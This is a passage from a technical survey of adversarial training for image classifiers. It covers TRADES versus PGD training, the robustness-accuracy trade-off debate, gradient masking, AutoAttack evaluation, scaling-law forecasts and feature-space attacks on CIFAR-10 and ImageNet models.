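4. Update the weights once on the clean loss plus the weighted divergence.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and his colleagues used ε = 0.031 and K = 10 steps of size 0.007. The search for x′ starts from the clean image x plus noise of only about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 colour scale. Without this noise, x′ would start equal to x, so the two predictions would be identical and the divergence would be zero, its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so its sign gives no direction and x′ would never move. PGD on the ordinary loss doesn't have this problem, because the clean image is not normally a minimum of that loss.

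The two-input linear classifier that illustrated PGD training can also illustrate TRADES. With weights (2, −1), image (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 at the worst allowed point, (0.4, 0.3). The model's probabilities for the true class are 0.690 and 0.622. The divergence is therefore

0.690 · log(0.690/0.622) + 0.310 · log(0.310/0.378) ≈ 0.010

With a weight of 6, the penalty is about 0.060. Adding the clean loss of 0.371 gives a TRADES loss of about 0.431. The PGD training loss at the same point is 0.474.

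### An attack that ignores the true label

The true label y appears in the clean loss but not in the penalty, so the attack in TRADES searches for any change that moves the prediction, even toward the correct answer. In the linear example, if the starting noise raises the margin slightly, every further step raises it more. The search then ends at (0.6, 0.1), where the model's confidence in the correct answer rises to 0.750. The divergence there is 0.009, almost as high as at the harmful point, (0.4, 0.3). This happens half the time, whereas PGD on the ordinary loss always ends at the harmful point. A linear model with two inputs cannot show how often the search goes the wrong way in a deep network.

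TRADES also treats misclassified images differently. Suppose the model labels a frog "truck". PGD adversarial training attacks the image and then trains the model to predict "frog". The TRADES penalty trains the model to keep predicting "truck" throughout the perturbation set, and only the clean loss pulls it towards "frog". But the penalty doesn't need labels, so, as Zhang and his colleagues point out, it can use unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect.

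Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method, is similar in form to TRADES. It also penalises differences between the model's outputs on x and x′, but it compares the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, and it finds x′ with an ordinary attack on the true label.

| Method | What the attack raises | What the weight update lowers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | loss(f(x′), y) | loss(f(x′), y) |
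| Adversarial logit pairing | loss(f(x′), y) | a mix of loss(f(x), y) and loss(f(x′), y), plus the ℓ2 distance between the logits |
| TRADES | KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) | loss(f(x), y) plus the weighted KL divergence |

Zhang and his colleagues object that the ℓ2 penalty in logit pairing has no theoretical backing. They also object that the PGD objective may be a loose bound on robust error and may not capture the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

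### The original results

To see what the weight does, Zhang and his colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of the weight and tested each model with 20-step PGD. Five of the ten results appear here.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
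| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by four, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by six points and reduces clean accuracy by five. The loss was much smaller on MNIST with ε = 0.1, where clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%.

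The main comparison used a wide residual network and a weight of 6. The TRADES model reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 47.0%. TRADES therefore raised natural error by 2.4 points and lowered measured boundary error by 12. With a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.6% and 49.1%, better than the PGD-trained model on both measures. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps hardly changed the results. The lead over PGD training is less impressive now that Rice and colleagues have matched the published TRADES result using PGD training with early stopping.

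TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. Entrants defended classifiers for the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset against the five best attacks from another track. The attacks had access only to the predicted label. The organisers scored each defence by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that made it misclassify an image, and the TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.4%. Success against black-box attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than success in a white-box test, but these attacks had the advantage of coming from other teams.

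### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

The weight sweep shows a trade-off for one network, one dataset and one method, but not whether any classifier could avoid it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that sometimes no classifier can avoid the trade-off, even with unlimited training data.

They constructed a two-class problem in which the input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the true label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average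 is right more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can do much better on both clean and robust accuracy. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. But when the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, the input looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same label. Tsipras and his colleagues prove that a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ, so 96% clean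 accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy and 99% allows at most 19%.

They also trained image classifiers on different amounts of data. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. They take this as a sign that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from features like the weak ones, which are predictive but easy to reverse.

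One objection to the trade-off is that people classify photographs accurately and aren't fooled by small pixel changes, so a robust and accurate classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if an ideal classifier exists, today's models may still depend on such features and lose accuracy without them.

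### The case against

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including TRADES first author Hongyang Zhang, checked whether real images resemble these constructions. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the usual limit of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.094, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. The perturbation sets around images of different classes therefore don't overlap.

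If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest point is both accurate and robust. If an image of a frog is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from the frogs and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still answers "frog". For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255. This argument does not apply to the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap, and their theorem applies only when the attacker can move each weak feature the full distance between the two class averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the data.

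Their proof assumes that the classifier knows every image that could belong to each class, while a training set contains only a sample. The existence of a robust classifier also doesn't guarantee that it can be learned. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of distributions. In this family, every distribution has a perfectly robust classifier, and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one. According to the paper, these two facts don't imply that a classifier that is both robust and accurate can be learned from data.

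Experiments by Yang and his colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the gap was far wider, with 93.5% accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images. TRADES with a weight of 6 had a similar gap under attack, 91.2% against 48.6%. Adding dropout, which switches off random activations during training, raised the TRADES model's robust accuracy to 52.3% and its clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. For the PGD-trained model, dropout improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. Raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 3 without dropout slightly improved both accuracies, unlike in the original sweep. Every robust model's clean accuracy was still at least seven points below the 93.8% achieved by ordinary training.

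Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, take a position between these two. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to limited data combined with the model's inductive bias, which is its preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They study linear regression in which the true function has no error on clean or altered inputs, and every altered training input is paired with the correct answer. Even then, training on the altered inputs can make the model worse.

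For example, let the true weights be (1, 0, 1) and suppose the training set contains only the input (0, 0, 1). Of the many sets of weights that fit it, the learner chooses the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which is wrong by 1 on the first weight. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest solution splits this equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error on the first weight falls to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now also wrong by 0.5. The average squared error on test inputs goes up if their second entry has more than three times the variance of their first.

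If too little data causes the loss of clean accuracy, more data should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and PGD training narrowed as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training did relatively better with few images. But Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, if the perturbations are small, the gap first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks, and finally disappears. The two experiments may have covered different stages of this pattern.

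Raghunathan et al. also tested robust self-training, a method other researchers had proposed. It trains an ordinary model, uses it to label 500,000 extra images, and then trains a robust model on the original and extra images together. They prove that this removes the trade-off in their regression setting. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step gradient attack, it improved both the standard and robust accuracy of PGD adversarial training and TRADES.

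| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |

A variant that used the extra images only for a consistency penalty, without the guessed labels, reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. Being able to use unlabelled images therefore helps less by itself than it might seem, because the model also needs some information about what the images show, such as guessed labels.

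For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the case against an inherent trade-off is stronger. The classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and extra data improves both accuracies at once. Tsipras et al.'s theorem still applies when classes overlap or perturbations are much larger. In practice, robust models still lose some clean accuracy. With the same extra images, the best one was 4.6 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary model.

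### Newer losses

Researchers have kept the structure of TRADES, a clean loss plus a penalty on changed predictions, and modified its parts. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several versions on CIFAR-10, using the same wide network and data, with three runs for each version. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a harder test than the 20-step PGD used in the original TRADES paper.

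| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% |

TRADES leads PGD training by only 1.3 points here, compared with almost ten in 2019. TRADES-AWP adds adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, and gains about three points without losing clean accuracy. IKL-AT replaces the KL divergence with a modified version. Sournac and colleagues' method, EV-AT, has the network output a distribution over possible class probabilities to represent how much evidence supports its answer, and penalizes changes in that evidence.

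EV-AT beats plain TRADES by more than three points on clean images and by 2.5 points under attack, so this network can do better than the TRADES trade-off curve with the same data. Part of the gain comes from EV-AT's use of weight perturbation. In a test with a different scheme for varying the training images, removing weight perturbation lowered EV-AT's average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.5% to 68.5%, level with TRADES-AWP. Plain TRADES was unstable under that scheme, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.7% and a standard deviation of almost eight points across the three runs.

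The comparison also covers models that can decline to answer when they are unsure. Under AutoAttack, again with the different image scheme, TRADES-AWP could answer only 26% of images while keeping its error rate at 5%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence, which robust accuracy alone doesn't show.

Other recent gains over TRADES are small. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.4 points above the best of four older methods, one of which is TRADES. Zhong derives a family of smooth adversarial losses from his theory and reports that they beat TRADES in both clean and robust accuracy in every setting he tried.

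In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied which training images cause PGD training to lose clean accuracy. They picked out the images that the model classified correctly but that a change of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness and, with a suitable setting, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training therefore seems unnecessary for robustness.

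Their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on those borderline images and adds a consistency penalty. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 79.7% and 47.6% for TRADES. The difference in robustness is about as large as the variation between runs, but the four-point gain in clean accuracy is much larger. With a wider network, RAAT's advantage in clean accuracy shrank to about two points (87.5% against 85.4%), and TRADES was marginally more robust (51.9% against 51.8%).

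## How well do PGD and TRADES models resist the attacks they were trained for?

The original papers measured robust accuracy mainly with PGD, the same kind of search used in training. Stronger tests have since lowered the CIFAR-10 scores of both methods by about three points, and those of some other defences by more than 20.

### Gradient masking

The two-input linear classifier from the earlier sections shows how easily gradient masking can make an attack fail. Its weights are (2, −1), its image is (0.5, 0.2), and changing each input by 0.3 is enough to flip its prediction. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 doesn't change the sign of any score, so every prediction stays the same, but the margin grows from 0.8 to 800. The gradient of the loss is then roughly proportional to e^(−800), which is so small that a computer stores it as zero. PGD started at the image therefore never moves, and the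 model looks perfectly robust even though changing each input by 0.3 still flips its prediction.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and seven relied on masked gradients.

Some of these defences process the image with a step that has no useful gradient. Rounding each colour value to one of a few levels is an example, since the output stays constant except where it jumps from one level to the next. Athalye and his colleagues attacked such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get a prediction, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, the approximation can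 just return the input, which gives it a slope of 1.

When a defence randomly alters the image or the network, a single gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A few defences clean the image with a long optimisation loop, and gradients computed through the loop vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid computing these gradients by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

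These attacks reduced five of the seven defences to 5% accuracy or less and a sixth to 9%. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. PGD adversarial training, which did not mask its gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031. This result did not contradict the original claims. The ninth defence, a variant of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples made against an earlier model, kept 15% at about half that limit.

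Athalye and his colleagues also list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

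Mądry and colleagues had tested their model for all of these signs. But a model can show none of them and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned of this after other researchers began to treat the list as a conclusive test.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers were testing defences with attacks of very uneven quality. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed badly chosen step sizes, the cross-entropy loss and a lack of variety among the attacks. Their alternative, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model:

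- APGD with cross-entropy: a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
- Targeted APGD: the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB: a search for the smallest change that reaches each of those nine classes, using the gradients of the class scores.
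- Square Attack: a random search with up to 5,000 queries. It sees the model's scores but uses no gradients.

The loss in targeted APGD is a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simplest form, for a correctly classified image, DLR is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if a designer multiplies every score by 1,000. Scaling the scores, which hid the linear classifier's gradient, therefore has no effect on this loss. Croce and Hein found such scaling in a published CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy but 41.2% under the targeted version.

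AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
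| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 85.3% | 58% | 53.4% |
| FGSM with random start (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| "Free" training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 86.1% | 46.2% | 41.5% |

On MNIST, AutoAttack lowered the PGD-trained model's robust accuracy from 89.6% to 88.5% and the TRADES model's from 95.6% to 92.8%. Two CIFAR-10 defences fell much further, one from a reported 66.9% to 26.9% and the other from 31.4% to zero.

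The scores under the separate attacks also give no sign that the gradients were misleading. Under Square Attack alone, which uses no gradients, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model had 53.1% accuracy and the TRADES model had 59.4%, several points higher than under the gradient attacks. Targeted APGD alone came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack result on both models.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. Later attacks such as LAFEAT, which uses deep features to guide its search, were designed to lower the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack while keeping the same limit on pixel changes.

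### TRADES runs that only look robust

The published TRADES model passed this test, but another TRADES run may not. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 models with a TRADES weight of 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. Two runs that differed only in random seed gave very different results.

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
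|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who chose between these models by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is only half as robust. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds much more often than PGD, which suggests gradient masking.

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten models at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

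| TRADES weight | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at a weight of 3 with batches of 128, but not at a weight of 1. The usual weight of 6 mostly avoids it. PGD results need the most caution at low weights. The original TRADES paper relied on PGD for its weight sweep, but it ran the sweep on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues found the failure less likely than on CIFAR-100.

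Their diagnosis starts with a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It uses the gradient at the point where an attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise inside the perturbation set. A value near zero means that the attack has nearly converged. In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply, and in the same epoch the gradients at successive attack steps began to point in different directions. Plots of the loss around an image changed from smooth to jagged. At times the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones.

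Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the TRADES penalty, which does not use the label. They think the model can lower the penalty by making it hard for gradient steps to find inputs that change its predictions. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. When the instability began, the penalty's gradient spiked in several batches while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. This analysis comes largely from one unstable run, so it is only suggestive.

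Some runs recovered without help, with a small drop in clean training accuracy as FOSC fell back almost to zero. This gave Li and colleagues the idea for their repair, which monitors FOSC during training and adds Gaussian noise to the images whenever FOSC passes a threshold. They also suggest using safer settings or training again.

### PGD training and TRADES on equal terms

Most of the large lead TRADES had over PGD training in 2019 disappears in a fair comparison. Under AutoAttack, PGD training with early stopping scored 53.4% and TRADES scored 53.1%. Those two models came from different research groups, so their training differed in more than the loss. But in Sournac and colleagues' matched comparison, TRADES led by only 1.3 points.

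TRADES's lead over PGD may be larger with more data. It was 4.6 points in Raghunathan and colleagues' self-training results, but they measured it with a 20-step gradient attack rather than AutoAttack. The strongest recent CIFAR-10 models mostly use TRADES, but their developers did not train PGD versions at the same scale, so we can't tell from these models how much the TRADES loss contributes to robustness.

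Results also depend on tuning, and TRADES has an extra setting, the weight on its robustness term, whose best value depends on the network and data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES with 50 million generated images. When they lowered the weight from 6 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.2% and AutoAttack accuracy from 70.7% to 71.2%. The best robust accuracy, 71.3%, came at a weight of 3.

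### Where the gains came from

Since 2019, extra training data has raised robust accuracy far more than changes to the loss have. All the figures below are AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, except for TRADES, which used a nearly identical limit of 0.031.

| Model | Main change | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | attacks during training | 44.0% |
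| TRADES, 2019 | penalty on changed predictions | 53.1% |
| Robust self-training, 2019 | 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 59.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | images from a better generator | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | more compute, better divided | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | vision transformer, longer training | 75.0% |

Robust self-training still needed real photographs from outside the dataset. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, made those unnecessary. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one that produced more realistic images. Without outside photographs, they reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, which were 4.6 and eight points above the previous records.

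Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data while keeping the network and training length fixed. Trained only on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, their model reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Leaving out the original photographs altogether lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Other networks probably gain less from generated images, because the model was a vision transformer, a type of network that overfits badly on small datasets.

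Diffusion models can also be useful for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training the classifier's internal activations to resemble those of a diffusion model.

Architecture made a smaller difference until recently. A redesigned wide residual network raised Wang and colleagues' record by only 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer has a third as many parameters (adjustable weights) as the record-holding residual network, but matched or slightly beat it at 71.3%. A larger transformer reached 72.2% with the same amount of training and 75.0% with five times as much.

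### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how much more data and larger networks could improve robustness. They trained eight wide residual networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images at seven levels of quality. Every model used TRADES with a weight of 5.

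They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones. The formula predicted the loss well on two quality levels held out from the fit.

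The formula also shows how to divide a given amount of computing power between a larger network and more images. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute is best used on a network about three times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network more than five times as large but less than twice as many images, because the model learns less from poor images.

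By this measure, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too little data. With the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than their 267-million-parameter model. The largest run trained a 94-layer network on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million unique generated images and some original photographs. The network's accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

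But the fitted E is well above zero, so Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The forecast is fragile because it extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude, although a more elaborate formula gave a similar limit. Its constants also describe only wide residual networks trained in one particular way. A different design could follow a better curve, as the transformer results of Wu and colleagues suggest. The forecast therefore makes a stronger case against simply enlarging existing methods than for a limit on all methods.

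### Images that people misclassify too

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the clean versions.

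The people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, around 25 points lower than on the clean versions. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predict.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it recognised the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. The attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle without changing any colour value by more than 8/255. In the rest, people could not clearly make out any class.

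Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that benchmarks should leave them out, because giving the original label to a picture that now shows something else does not make a model more robust in any useful sense.

The results for humans are rough, because all three participants belonged to the research team and the attack was aimed at the model rather than at them. The model had also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some may have been hard to recognise from the start. Even so, the study undermines the assumption that a change within 8/255 always preserves an image's class.

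It also complicates Yang and colleagues' argument that the trade-off is avoidable. That argument rests on the wide gap they measured between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, but a photograph can be much closer to an image outside the dataset that people would put in a different class.

### The best results in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by AutoAttack accuracy and corrects the ranking when a stronger attack gives a lower figure. In April 2026 it still placed Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. Wu and colleagues reported 75.0% for their largest transformer, but that figure is their own measurement and did not lead the ranking.

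The model in second place adds MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in a finished model's activations, to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, but accuracy fell to 73.10% under APGD combined with BPDA, below the score of the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below the original network. The corrections matter because AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness when a defence interferes with gradients.

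*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, reports a top AutoAttack score of 62.12% on ImageNet, at the smaller limit of 4/255. The model with that score also uses MeanSparse, so a BPDA attack might lower the figure. The newest model in the survey dates from 2024.

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
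|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the leading model loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is almost six points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Some of that six-point gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average gap in clean accuracy shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models, and over half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a score for an ordinary model of the exact one.

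## Can an attack on deep features succeed within the same pixel limit?

All four attacks in AutoAttack work from the model's final class scores. A white-box attacker can also use the inner layers' activations to guide the search. Unlike attacks that drop the pixel limit, such a feature-guided attack searches the same ε-bounded perturbation set as PGD, but its objective depends on deep features.

The two-input classifier from the earlier sections shows what an attacker might gain by targeting an inner layer. Suppose that layer computes h = 2x₁ − x₂ and the output layer multiplies h by 1,000. On the image (0.5, 0.2), h is 0.8 and the margin is 800, so the gradient of the output loss rounds to zero and PGD doesn't change the image. The attacker instead picks a second image, (0.1, 0.6), which belongs to class −1 and has h = −0.4, and reduces the squared difference between the two values of h.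 That difference starts at (0.8 + 0.4)² = 1.44, and its gradient is (4.8, −2.4), which is large enough for PGD to follow. With ε = 0.3, the attacker reaches (0.2, 0.5), where h is −0.1 and the model assigns class −1.

Rescaling the output scores would also have solved this case. AutoAttack already includes an attack that rescales them, which is a reason to expect smaller gains from attacking deep features after AutoAttack has run.

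### Copying the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, gave an early version of this attack. The attacker starts from a source image x and chooses a guide image g from another class. If φₖ(x) is the list of activations at layer k, the attacker looks for

min over x′ of ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(g)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

Here δ is the pixel limit, which they usually set to 10/255. The objective contains no class label. But in a network whose layers run in sequence, the layers after k receive only φₖ(x′), so an exact match would make the network produce the same output for both images.

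The main test used Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, and a layer near its output with 4,096 activations. For 100 random pairs of source and guide, the network assigned the guide's class to 95 of the altered images and the source's class to none. Several other networks assigned the guide's class to 97% to 100% of the altered images. At 10/255, the attack cut the distance between the source's activations and the guide's to 12% of its original value on average, but only to 66% at an early layer.

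The altered images also had features typical of the guide's class. For 71 of 100 Caffenet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space among training images of the guide's class. Images optimised only to get a wrong label did not have features this typical of their new class.

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial examples could explain these results. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the attack. The distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its starting value, so the linear account seems insufficient. In an untrained Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, the attack again cut the distance near the output to 12%, so the network's structure may be partly responsible for the attack's success.

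None of these networks was trained adversarially, and 10/255 is two and a half times the limit that researchers commonly use for robust ImageNet models. The attack was also less reliable on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. In some of those cases, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the limit until traces of the guide became visible.

### Why feature objectives transfer better

On average, 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues made on one network also fooled other networks, though usually not into choosing the guide's class. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) designed the Activation Attack specifically to transfer between networks. It minimises the distance between the activations of the source image and those of a target image, using ten signed steps of size ε/10. It also uses momentum,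 which adds up the gradients from successive steps to keep the search direction steady.

They argue that networks trained on similar data learn similar intermediate features. If an attack on one model moves the features of a dog image towards those of a plane, it should have much the same effect in another model. The second model will classify the image as a plane only if both models also arrange their classes similarly in feature space, so that the same movement leads from dog to plane in each.

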